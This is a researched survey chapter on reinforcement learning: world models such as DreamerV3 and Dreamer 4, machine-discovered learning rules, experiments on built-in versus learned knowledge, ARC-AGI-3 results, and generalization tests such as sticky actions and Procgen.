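MuZero dropped the requirement that a world model be able to rebuild its own input, but another line of work kept it. One example is DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues presented in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). *Nature* published a later version of the paper in 2025.

At each step an encoder compresses the image into a short code, while a memory carries information forward from earlier steps. Before the encoder processes the new image, another part of the model predicts the image's code from the memory, which includes the last action. A decoder then rebuilds the image from the code and the memory, and other parts predict the reward and whether the episode will continue. Training penalises wrong predictions and poor reconstructions. It also adjusts the codes to make them more predictable, but with a tenth of the weight,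 because otherwise the model could predict the codes perfectly by giving every image the same one.

The agent improves its behaviour using sequences predicted by this model. Each sequence starts from a situation in the agent's past experience. A network called the actor picks an action, the world model predicts the next code and reward, and this repeats for about 15 steps. A second network, the critic, estimates the return beyond that point. Training makes the actor more likely to choose actions that led to better results than the critic had estimated. Researchers call these sequences of predicted codes and rewards "imagined", and the model produces them without generating images. In the real environment, DreamerV3 uses the actor's choice directly, without a search.

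Hafner and colleagues used one set of learning settings for more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari, simulated robots and 3D mazes. Reward sizes differ enormously between such tasks. Instead of clipping rewards as DQN did, DreamerV3 works on a compressed scale:

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

A reward of 10 becomes 2.4 and a reward of 1,000 becomes 6.9, so the larger one still counts for more. With these fixed settings, DreamerV3 did better than specialised methods in most of the domains. On Atari it beat MuZero overall at 200 million frames but lost clearly on some games, such as Breakout, where it scored 384 points and MuZero scored 799. In Montezuma's Revenge, DreamerV3 scored 1,852, MuZero 0 and a human player 4,753. Search helps little when the model has never encountered a reward to predict.

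The team also tested which training signal the world model depended on by stopping either the reconstruction error or the reward and value errors from shaping its codes. Across 14 tasks, performance depended mostly on reconstruction. DreamerV3's representations therefore come largely from predicting what it observes, whatever the reward is. People can decode its predictions into pictures, which is an advantage over MuZero, but the pictures don't show which parts of the code the actor responds to.

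### Diamonds in Minecraft

DreamerV3 is best known for finding diamonds in Minecraft, a game that puts the player in a new, randomly generated 3D world each time. Reaching a diamond takes a chain of steps, such as collecting wood and making a stone pickaxe and then an iron one. Experienced players need about 20 minutes. Earlier systems had found diamonds using recordings of human players or a curriculum, a sequence of tasks that people arranged. DreamerV3 used neither, and trained on a single graphics processor for nine days.

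All ten of the agents that Hafner and colleagues trained found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, but by the end of training an agent obtained a diamond in 0.4% of its episodes. None of the three other algorithms the team ran found any.

The agent also had some help. Besides a 64 by 64 pixel image, it received its health, its hunger, and a count of every item it carried. It could craft an item with a single action instead of clicking through a menu. The designers made it easier to break blocks, because an agent that picks its actions partly at random has trouble holding down a key.

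The reward probably mattered even more. The agent got one point the first time it obtained each of 12 items on the way to the diamond, plus tiny amounts for gaining or losing health. Its discount rate was 0.997 and the game runs at 20 steps per second, so a reward 50 seconds away counts for about 5% of its value, and one 20 minutes away counts for practically nothing. A reward for the diamond alone could hardly have influenced the first minutes of play. People who knew the game had chosen the 12 items, which led the agent from one step to the next.

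### Dreamer 4 and recorded play

Dreamer 4, the next version, learns Minecraft without playing it. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recordings of paid human players, including their mouse movements and key presses. DreamerV3 had needed about 1,400 hours of its own trial and error. Learning only from recordings would be much more practical for a robot, which could break things while learning.

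In the first phase of training, the world model learned to predict the recorded video. The agent then learned to imitate the players on 20 tasks and to predict rewards, which came from events marked in the recordings. Finally, the agent trained by reinforcement learning inside the world model, with a penalty for differing too much from the imitation policy. A penalty like this makes sense because an agent that trains against predicted rewards can score well by exploiting the model's mistakes.

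In 1,000 hour-long test episodes, Dreamer 4 got an iron pickaxe in 29% and a diamond in seven (0.7%). An imitation agent built on Gemma 3, a model pre-trained on text and images, got the iron pickaxe in 11%. Dreamer 4's diamond rate is not comparable with DreamerV3's 0.4%, because Dreamer 4 had twice as long per episode and followed a fixed list of subtasks that led to the diamond, but also had to work the crafting menus with a mouse.

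Hafner and colleagues tested the world model by having a person play inside it. The person completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. The world model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes changed for no reason. It learned most of what it knew about the game from video alone and needed few recorded actions. With actions for just 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, its accuracy on one measure of image similarity was 85% of what it reached with all the actions, and on another measure it was 100%.

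| System | Input | Source of lookahead or practice | Must rebuild its input | Human play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | encoded board | true rules | no | none |
| MuZero | encoded board or screen images | learned model | no | none |
| DreamerV3 in Minecraft | images, item counts, health | learned model | yes | none |
| Dreamer 4 | images | learned model | yes | 2,541 hours |

### A learning rule found by machine

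In all these systems, people wrote the rule that turns experience into weight changes. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) called it an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to ideas as basic as value functions and temporal-difference learning. A team with the same lead author later reported in *Nature* that a machine had found a better rule than the hand-written ones (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025, *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*).

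The method has two levels of learning. On the lower level, a population of agents learns many different tasks. All the agents use the current version of the learning rule, which determines how each one updates its policy and a set of predictions. On the upper level, the system uses the whole population's experience to improve the rule. The designers did not specify everything the agents should predict. Some of the resulting predictions are about upcoming large rewards, and others are about how uncertain the agent's policy will be a little later.

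According to a reader's summary, davidlxu (2026), in *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, the first rule, Disco57, had an interquartile mean (the average over the middle half of the results) of 13.86 on Atari. If the scores follow the usual scale, where 1 is human level, this is almost 14 times human level. Disco57 also worked on benchmarks that weren't used to discover it, including the dungeon game NetHack, and these results are better evidence of generality than the Atari score. Disco103, which was discovered using a more varied set of environments, was stronger still.

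This is a loss for safety, because researchers can at least learn from DQN's source code what each update is for. With a discovered rule, they have to investigate even that. People still choose the training environments and their rewards.

### Simulators, rewards and resets

These runs show that a single training method can produce very strong play in quite different games without human examples, and that a learned model can replace the rules in planning. All of them except Dreamer 4's depended on an enormous amount of easily generated practice. DreamerV3 played 64 copies of Minecraft at once, and AlphaZero played 44 million chess games in nine hours. Failure had no lasting consequences, because the system could start again in a new game or world.

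Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that real environments may offer neither easy resets nor accurate simulators, and that learning from scratch by trial and error may be impractical there. Dreamer 4 shows one way around this, but it requires thousands of hours of recorded human play, so it isn't an option for tasks that no one has recorded.

The rewards were also unusually clear. The rules of chess define a win, and a program can check whether the player has picked up a diamond. Zhu describes reward design as a separate engineering problem and gives the example of a robot whose reward might combine success, speed, energy use and safety. Someone has to decide how much risk to accept for a faster result, because neither the camera images nor a better world model can determine that trade-off.

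## Controlled comparisons of built-in and learned knowledge

To find out which parts of its designers' help a system needs, researchers change one thing and keep the rest the same. A training run alone can't show this, because it only measures what the system achieves with all of that help. Some researchers have replaced hand-made settings in a program with learned ones. Others have redrawn a game so that human players can't use their prior knowledge, and then timed them.

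### What DQN's designers supplied

The abstract of DeepMind's 2015 *Nature* paper mentions only the pixels and the score as DQN's inputs. The body of the paper lists slightly more prior knowledge. The team knew the input would be images, so they chose sliding filters. They also gave the agent the number of lives the player had left and the number of available actions, though not what each action did.

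The life count affected what the agent learned because training treated losing a life as the end of the game. In Breakout, the agent loses no points for missing the ball. Suppose it can expect a return of 4 from its remaining lives after a miss. The ordinary target for the move that misses is 0 + 0.99 × 4 = 3.96, but if losing a life ends the game, the target is 0. If a move that saves the ball is worth 5, the gap between the two moves grows from about 1 to 5. The network gets a much stronger signal to keep the ball in play because someone built into training the knowledge that losing lives is bad.

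The filters rely on a pattern meaning much the same thing wherever it appears on the screen. Scrambling the pixels in a fixed order would preserve all the information but make the filters of little use.

DQN also held each action for four frames, so it made 15 decisions per second of play. This built in the assumption that finer control is rarely necessary, and it made exploration easier because each random move carried the player further. Reward clipping built in the assumption that how often the agent scores matters more than how many points it scores each time.

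All of this is knowledge about what Atari games are generally like, not about Breakout or Pong in particular, so "without domain knowledge" is too strong if the domain is Atari.

### Replacing settings with learned ones

Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much such settings contribute. They built an agent that learned its own replacements for four of them, then put the hand-made versions back one at a time. Like DreamerV3, the agent had an actor and a critic, but it had no world model. They trained it separately on each of 57 Atari games, with eight runs per game.

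| Hand-made setting | Learned replacement | Replacement compared with the hand-made setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hold each action for 4 frames | The network chooses how long to hold it, up to 6 steps | almost as good |
| Fixed discount rate | Training adjusts the rate | slightly better |
| Clipped rewards | PopArt, which rescales returns | clearly worse overall |
| Small grey screens, stacked in fours | Full-size colour screens and a network with memory | better |

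PopArt tracks the mean μ and the standard deviation σ (the typical spread) of the returns in a game, and trains the network on the rescaled value:

n = (return − μ) / σ

A return of 900 in a game where returns average 500 with a spread of 200 becomes 2, as does a return of 9 in a game where they average 5 with a spread of 2. The same learning rate therefore works in both games, and big rewards still count for more than small ones.

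Clipping nevertheless stayed well ahead of PopArt overall. Hessel and colleagues suggest that rewarding an agent for how often it scores is a good strategy in many Atari games, apart from any effect clipping has on scale. PopArt did much better in several games, such as Centipede, where clipping left the agent stuck with a poor policy. The worst results came from agents with no solution at all, which learned from the raw scores or from undiscounted returns and performed very poorly.

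The screen comparison is harder to interpret because the agent with full-size colour screens also had a memory, which the agent with the standard grey screens lacked. The colour-screen agent's better result could have come from the memory, so it doesn't show that raw screens are better in themselves. The experiments also can't measure the value of the life count, because none of the agents used it.

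The team then moved two agents, one with all the learned replacements and one with the Atari settings, to 28 simulated control tasks without further tuning. The agent with learned replacements did much better on average. It also did better overall than an agent that other researchers had tuned for these tasks, although the tuned agent was ahead on a few. The agents observed lists of numbers describing the simulated body, not images, so the result concerns timing, discounting and reward scale but not vision.

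These results suggest that some of the knowledge built into a standard Atari agent is useful but not essential on Atari, and hurts performance elsewhere. Even with the learned replacements, people still set the six-step limit, the speed at which PopArt updates its averages, and the rate at which the discount changes.

### How much people already know

People already know how to bounce a ball off a wall before they play Breakout, as Kumaran and Hassabis pointed out when they presented DQN. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this kind of knowledge helps. They made a platform game where the player must fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They then changed the game's appearance or controls but kept its structure and shortest route the same.

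A different group of 120 people, recruited online, played each version. They knew which keys to use but not what the goal was.

| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
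| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| The same textures, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues about objects hidden | 20 | 40 |

The plain blocks also made people less likely to go to the key before the door. Nearly everyone did so in the original game, but only 42 of the 120 did with the blocks, because nothing on the screen suggested that one block opened another.

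The expectation that anything standing out from the background is worth a visit mattered more than recognising a key or a spike. Hiding the objects among decoys took this expectation away and slowed players more than the misleading pictures did. Dubey and colleagues note that infants seem to have some notion of objects at two months, sort things by similarity at three to five months, and recognise individual objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. The knowledge that children acquire earliest was also the most useful to players, though this ranking comes from a single game.

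To check whether the redrawn game was simply harder to see, the team ran an RL agent with an exploration bonus on smaller versions of the game, because the full one was too hard for it. Plain blocks, decoys and textured backgrounds made no significant difference to the agent. But it needed almost twice as many steps when each platform and ladder looked different from the others, probably because its sliding filters have the assumption about similarity built in. That assumption is a form of prior knowledge, which the agent supposedly lacked.

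A preliminary test with a simpler game suggests that this knowledge explains part of the human advantage. Forty people needed about 3,000 key inputs to finish the original game, and another 40 needed about 6,500 after the team had redrawn it. The agent needed around 4 million for either version. Redrawing the game therefore reduced the human lead from roughly 1,300 times to 600 times, but most of the gap remained. The players still knew about gravity and arrow keys, and that games have goals, which may explain some of the remaining gap. They may also learn faster from each attempt, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

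The 20-minute result also needs some caution, because the people who persisted with that version may not have been typical. So many others gave up that the team raised the payment from $1 to $2.25.

Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another small game, the screen showed a robot and a princess, with further rewards hidden in the empty space. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

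### A program with theories of objects

If knowledge of objects helps people learn fast, building it into a program should help the program learn faster too. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) tests such a program, EMPA, against 300 people and two deep RL agents, Double DQN and Rainbow, on 90 simple Atari-style games.

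EMPA assumes that a game consists of objects of various types, that something happens when objects touch, and that there are conditions for winning and losing. It learns the details by Bayesian inference, which scores each possible set of rules by how plausible it was beforehand and how well it explains what has happened since:

p(rules | observations) ∝ p(observations | rules) × p(rules)

If the player touches a box and the box moves, EMPA raises the probability of rules under which boxes are pushable and lowers the probability of rules under which boxes kill the player. It then looks for pairs of object types that it has not yet observed in contact, and plans a route that brings them together. It can spend many steps just to find out what a key does to a door. Once it has learned enough, it uses the most probable rules as a simulator and searches for a way to win.

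The team measured learning efficiency as:

efficiency = (levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / steps taken)

Winning all five levels in 1,000 steps gives 1 × 5/1,000 = 0.005. Winning two of the five in 250,000 steps gives 0.4 × 2/250,000 = 0.0000032, about 1,600 times lower.

EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games. Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22 of them. Rainbow was no better on average. In Bait, where the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key, EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps, as a typical person does. Double DQN won the first level as fast as people did, but it needed 250,000 steps to win the first two and had not won the rest after a million.

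The comparison favours EMPA in two ways. EMPA received a symbolic list of the objects and their positions, so it did not have to work from pixels. Its rules are also written in a subset of the Video Game Description Language, the same language that describes the test games. For games with ten types of object, this subset allows more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ sets of rules, but about 125 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one. The correct rules are always among these possibilities, which is not guaranteed for a network that starts from random weights.

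The deep RL agents were still moving mostly at random during the 1,000 steps in which people usually finished. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that these agents were not designed to learn quickly, and say they ran them to measure how much human-like knowledge might help.

The tests on EMPA's own parts are more informative, because they changed only one component. When the team replaced EMPA's planned exploration with random moves but kept its knowledge of objects and rules, EMPA failed badly on many games. Much of the benefit of knowing about objects seems to come from using that knowledge to choose what to try next. That fits the human experiment, in which hiding the objects among decoys made players do much worse.

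### Two hours of Atari

Learning in deep RL has become much faster since those comparisons. The usual test is Atari 100k, which Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues introduced in 2019 in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*. An agent gets 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games. At four frames per decision, that is 400,000 frames, or a little under two hours of play, compared with the equivalent of 38 days for DQN in 2015.

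EfficientZero was the first agent to pass the human benchmark on average under these conditions. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports a mean of 194% of the human score and a median of 109%. EfficientZero is a version of MuZero with extra training signals. The most important one trains the model to predict a hidden state after each action that matches the hidden state it computes from the real next screen. This signal contains no knowledge specific to a game, such as facts about ghosts or ladders. It provides more information from each screen than MuZero's own training signals, which are scarce in two hours of play.

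Planning is not essential either. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent called BBF that learns action values without a world model. After two hours of play, its interquartile mean score was slightly above the human level. BBF uses a much larger network than DQN and updates it many times per step of play, so those two hours of play can require more than two hours of computing.

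These results considerably weaken the claim that deep RL needs hundreds of times as much practice as people do, but they do not settle the question. Kaiser and colleagues chose the 26 games partly because existing agents could already learn them, and the set does not include Montezuma's Revenge. The human benchmark also comes from a player with about two hours of practice, whereas most people are competent within minutes. An agent could therefore match people after two hours of practice and still be far behind them after five minutes.

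AXIOM (Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2025), a program from the company VERSES, is designed for the first few minutes of learning. It learns from images, with a built-in assumption that the screen consists of objects. One part groups pixels into objects with a position, a colour and a size. Another sorts the objects into types. The remaining parts learn simple patterns of motion and how these change when objects come close to each other. The model adds a new pattern when the existing ones don't explain what has happened, and merges redundant ones. It does not use the gradual weight adjustments of a neural network.

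The team gave AXIOM, BBF and DreamerV3 10,000 steps in each of ten games. It reports that AXIOM's average reward matched or exceeded that of the other two in every game, often after about half of the steps. Unlike EMPA, AXIOM had to find the objects in the image itself. However, the team designed the games, and their simple shapes in plain colours make objects easy to find. The result is therefore good evidence that assumptions about objects speed up learning when they are true, but weak evidence about cluttered scenes where it is unclear what counts as an object.

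### Unfamiliar games without instructions

An agent's designers know the Atari games in advance and can adjust their methods to them. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is meant to prevent this by using new turn-based puzzle games, many of them unpublished. The games come without instructions, so players must work out both the rules and the goal. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no preparation solved all 135 environments as a group, which does not mean that each person solved every game.

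The score depends on how many actions the AI system needs compared with a human baseline, the second-best of ten first-time players:

score for a level = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If the baseline player needs 10 actions and the system needs 100, the system scores 1% for that level. The formula makes low scores look especially bad, and intermediate scores are ambiguous. A total of 62.7% could come from winning every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline player, or from matching that player on some levels and failing the others.

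| 2026 | Model | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | official test | 0.50% |
| by July | GPT-5.6 Sol | official test | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | official test | 30.2% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own run and settings | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The best score in the launch reports was 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The 0.50% comes from an April revision of the foundation's paper.

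A harness is the software that passes observations to a model and its actions back to the game. The two results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much this software matters. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's settings kept the reasoning and summarised older material when it became too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, with these settings, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got beyond the first. A model that loses its reasoning has to keep rediscovering the rules, so the low score measured its memory as well as its ability to learn.

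ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the latest results, from 3 September. The Standard harness lets a model choose what notes to keep, and the Provider Adapter keeps the model's reasoning between steps, much as OpenAI's settings did. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It turned the games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. EMPA does something similar, but nobody had given Astra a language for describing games.

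All the models in the table were pre-trained on text and images made by people, in which keys and doors are common. The scores therefore measure how quickly a system that has already learned a great deal of human knowledge can master an unfamiliar game, not what a system can learn from pixels and reward alone.

Some of the progress may also come from preparation, since Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format had become public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private test with similar puzzles, and did worse than the predecessor when a game combined its rules in a less familiar way. These results are consistent with training on similar puzzles but do not prove it. The same doubt applies to Astra, which came out even later.

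A harness that people wrote for one known environment transferred very badly to an unfamiliar one. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with it in the known environment and 0% in the unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder's report on tests with Duke University.

At least one entry learned from scratch. StochasticGoose, from the research company Tufa Labs, won the preview contest in summer 2025 with a score of 12.58%, when language models were doing poorly. It trained a small network during play to predict which actions would change the screen, and used the predictions to explore. This method was closer to the exploration bonuses used in Atari research than to a language model. The preview had only a few games, so its percentages are not comparable with those in the table.

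### The dispute over learning from experience

Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard RL textbook, argued one side of the dispute in a short 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had built their own understanding of the problem into their systems. This helped for a while, but then progress stalled, and general methods that could use more computing power overtook those systems. He singled out search and learning as two such methods. Sutton concluded that people should build in the ability to discover things rather than what they have already discovered.

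Gary Marcus had argued the opposite in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He pointed out that AlphaZero's tree search was designed by people, not learned from data. If a system celebrated for learning from scratch needed this much built-in structure for a game with perfect information, he expected more open-ended problems to need far more. His candidates for innate structure included representations of objects, causality and continuous movement through space and time.

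Part of this disagreement is about what counts as knowledge. Sutton is happy to build in search, which he regards as a general method, and he accepts sliding filters in vision. Marcus counts both as innate structure. Both accept that a learner needs some inductive bias, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. Their main disagreement is over whether designers should also build in knowledge of objects and causes or leave it to be learned.

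In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2017) proposed that machines should start out with something like a child's understanding of physics and of other people's minds. They based their case on learning speed. In the Atari game Frostbite, DQN scored less than a tenth as high as humans after more than 450 times as much practice. They left open whether people are born with this understanding or learn it very early. If people learn it, a program might too, which would weaken the case for writing it in by hand.

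The Frostbite result is out of date, since Agent57 passed the human benchmark on every game in the usual set and EfficientZero passed it on average after two hours of play. Sutton would predict roughly this pattern. The experiments by Hessel and colleagues also support his view, though clipping is an exception. The results from EMPA and AXIOM support Marcus's view, because knowledge of objects made learning much faster in worlds that consisted of simple objects. Both sides ran their own experiments. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, co-wrote the study of Atari settings, and two of the EMPA researchers also co-wrote the paper with Lake.

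The ARC-AGI-3 results don't clearly support either side. The best systems have no hand-written theory of objects, as Sutton would wish, but they learned from an enormous record of human thought. Silver and Sutton consider that record a limitation. Their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* predicted that agents would gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from their own experience, and that this experience would eventually far exceed the supply of human data. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* summarises their proposal as agents with world models that keep adapting for months or years instead of training once.

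AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for mathematical proofs, began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then produced around 100 million more through reinforcement learning. This shows that a system can use experience to go far beyond human examples, but not that it can do without them at the start. A proof checker also gives a perfectly reliable reward, as the rules of chess do.

### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

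After leaving DeepMind, where he helped create AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero, David Silver founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company relies on learning from experience, and Silver wants it to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence". In February 2026, The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* reported that he was raising about $1 billion. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company was valued at $5 billion by September. Its new cofounders include Junhyuk Oh, who led the work on machine-discovered learning rules. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Google Cloud is to supply the computing.

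The company has so far announced funding, staff and computers, but no trained system with test results. Its founders have an outstanding record, though their best-known work is on games with a clear reward and unlimited practice.

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes their starting point, which they call the "big world hypothesis". It holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's knowledge is always approximate and needs constant updating. If this is right, success in a perfect simulator like the one AlphaZero used is a poor guide to success outside one.

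Sutton also claims that catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, is "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. The algorithm resets a few little-used units at a time so that they can learn something new. He and his colleagues at the University of Alberta published it in *Nature* in 2024, before Oak Lab existed. They mainly tested it on a different problem, in which a network gradually loses the ability to learn new things. The results are evidence that the method keeps a network able to learn, but not that it preserves what the network already knows. Oak Lab has yet to present its own agent that can keep learning and retain what it has learned.

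## Tests of skill on changed tasks

An agent with a high score in Breakout may have learned how a ball bounces off a paddle, or only reactions that work on one exact screen layout. Its training score can be the same in both cases. To find out which it learned, researchers change something in the game that a person would hardly notice and measure the score again without further training. If the score doesn't fall much, the skill did not depend on the detail they changed. A drop is harder to interpret, because the change may have made the game harder, or the agent may never have played well. A good test therefore needs the agent's score before the change, and the scores of people and of random play on both versions.

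### Breakout with a moved paddle

Kansky and colleagues (2017) ran this kind of test on Breakout in *Schema Networks*. They kept the physics and changed the layout. In one version the paddle sat a few pixels higher, and in another a wall stood in the middle of the screen. A third had a block of bricks that reappeared in a random place after each hit. The last had no bricks and three balls to keep in the air.

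They compared two kinds of program. A3C is a deep RL method with an actor and a critic, which trains on several copies of a game at once. A Schema Network gets a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels, and learns rules of cause and effect. Each rule is a set of conditions that must all hold, and the program predicts an event if at least one of its rules applies:

event = (A and B) or (C and D and E) or ...

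The program then plans backwards from a reward to the actions that would produce it. The rules for how balls move are the same in every version, so the program can plan in a new layout without further learning.

| Version of Breakout | A3C, pixels only | A3C, pixels and object information | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | not reported | not reported | 36.3 |
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
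| Wall in the middle | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Bricks that move to a random place | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

A3C seems to do very badly with the moved paddle, but there is no A3C score for the standard game, so we can't tell how much its performance dropped. Some of the weakness may come from too little training, since A3C had trained on only 200,000 frames, compared with 10 million for the first DQN. Its score with the moved paddle also had a standard deviation of 20 points. The Schema Network's 36.3 is not a true baseline either, because the network had trained on a smaller game, Mini Breakout.

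A3C did far worse than the Schema Network even when it also received object information, so that information can't fully explain the difference.

Kansky and colleagues also tested what the programs had learned about reward. Bricks of six colours added a point and bricks of two colours subtracted one. They trained both programs with the bricks in random positions until neither program was improving, then put all the good bricks on one side and all the bad ones on the other. The Schema Network aimed for the good side and averaged 5.8. A3C showed no preference and averaged −3.8 from pixels, or 1.6 with object information. This is better evidence than the moved-paddle test because undertraining is a less likely explanation, although the scores again varied a lot.

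More recent work has tried to rule out that the change itself makes a game harder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses altered Atari games that are supposed to be easier than the originals, and has people play some of them as a check. In Bank Heist with two police cars, people scored 242, about the same as their 269 in the original. In one variant of Asterix they scored 20,384, around 15 times their original 1,358. But random play also scored about nine times as much there, so most of the increase seems to come from the variant giving out points more freely. The check supports the claim that the variants are not harder for people, but raw scores can't show how much easier they are.

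### Memorised sequences of moves

The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers, and the emulator starts every game in the same state, so the same joystick moves always lead to the same result. The evolutionary method that beat DQN on Space Invaders in 2013 used a fixed sequence of moves.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated the problem with a deliberately crude program called the Brute. The Brute identifies a situation only by the exact history that led to it. It replays the best sequence of moves it has found, with an occasional random move to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison under different rules, it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

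Their remedy is called sticky actions. On each frame, the emulator has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of taking the new one. A person would experience this as a slightly sluggish joystick, since the chance of a delay of four frames or more is only 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%. But the delays disrupt memorised sequences. If a sequence changes action 20 times, the chance that every change happens on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

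| Game | Brute, no noise | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no noise | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without noise, the Brute beat DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders, so a high score alone did not prove that an agent responded to the screen. DQN's scores barely changed with the noise, which is good evidence that the method doesn't rely on memorised sequences. However, Machado and colleagues trained the agents again with the noise on, so the result doesn't cover DQN agents trained without it, which might have done worse.

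In 2015, DeepMind began each test game with a random number of idle moves as a precaution. Machado and colleagues point out that programs like the Brute still do well under this rule, because everything after the start remains predictable.

### New levels in Procgen

Sticky actions disturb a game's timing but don't change its content, so an Atari agent still plays through the same few screens millions of times. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple Atari-style games built at OpenAI to test agents on new content. A program generates each level, including the layout, the pictures and the positions of enemies. An agent can therefore train on one set of levels and be tested on levels it has never seen. The difference between its scores on the two sets is called the generalisation gap.

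The team trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, for 200 million steps on each set. With small sets, the agents did much better on their training levels than on new ones in almost every game. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close this gap. By contrast, a person who has finished a few levels of a platform game can usually cope with the next.

Larger training sets often raised the score on the training levels too, which is unusual in machine learning, where more examples are normally harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues think the easier levels in a large set prepare the agent for the harder ones. Larger networks learned faster and did better on new levels, while the small network from DeepMind's 2015 Atari work hardly learned at all.

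A second experiment was closer to the way Atari agents train. The levels always appeared in the same order, and an agent moved on to the next only after finishing the current one. Agents became competent on the first several levels and seemed to be making steady progress. When the team put the levels in random order, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing that worked on levels in general. A rising training score therefore can't rule out that Atari agents are equally brittle, although this experiment doesn't prove that they are.

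A small gap between training and test scores can be misleading. In some Procgen games, the gap is small only because the agent plays badly on both sets of levels. Suppose random play earns 4 points, and an agent earns 5 on its training levels and 4 on new ones. The gap is only one point, but nothing the agent learned has carried over. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) includes "missing random floor" in its subtitle, so researchers are still arguing about how to interpret the gap.

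Researchers still use Procgen to test generalization. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) follows the standard procedure for the benchmark's easy setting, training agents on 200 levels and testing them on an unlimited supply of new ones. Generalization remains an open problem. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, describes poor performance outside the training conditions as the main obstacle to using reinforcement learning in the real world.

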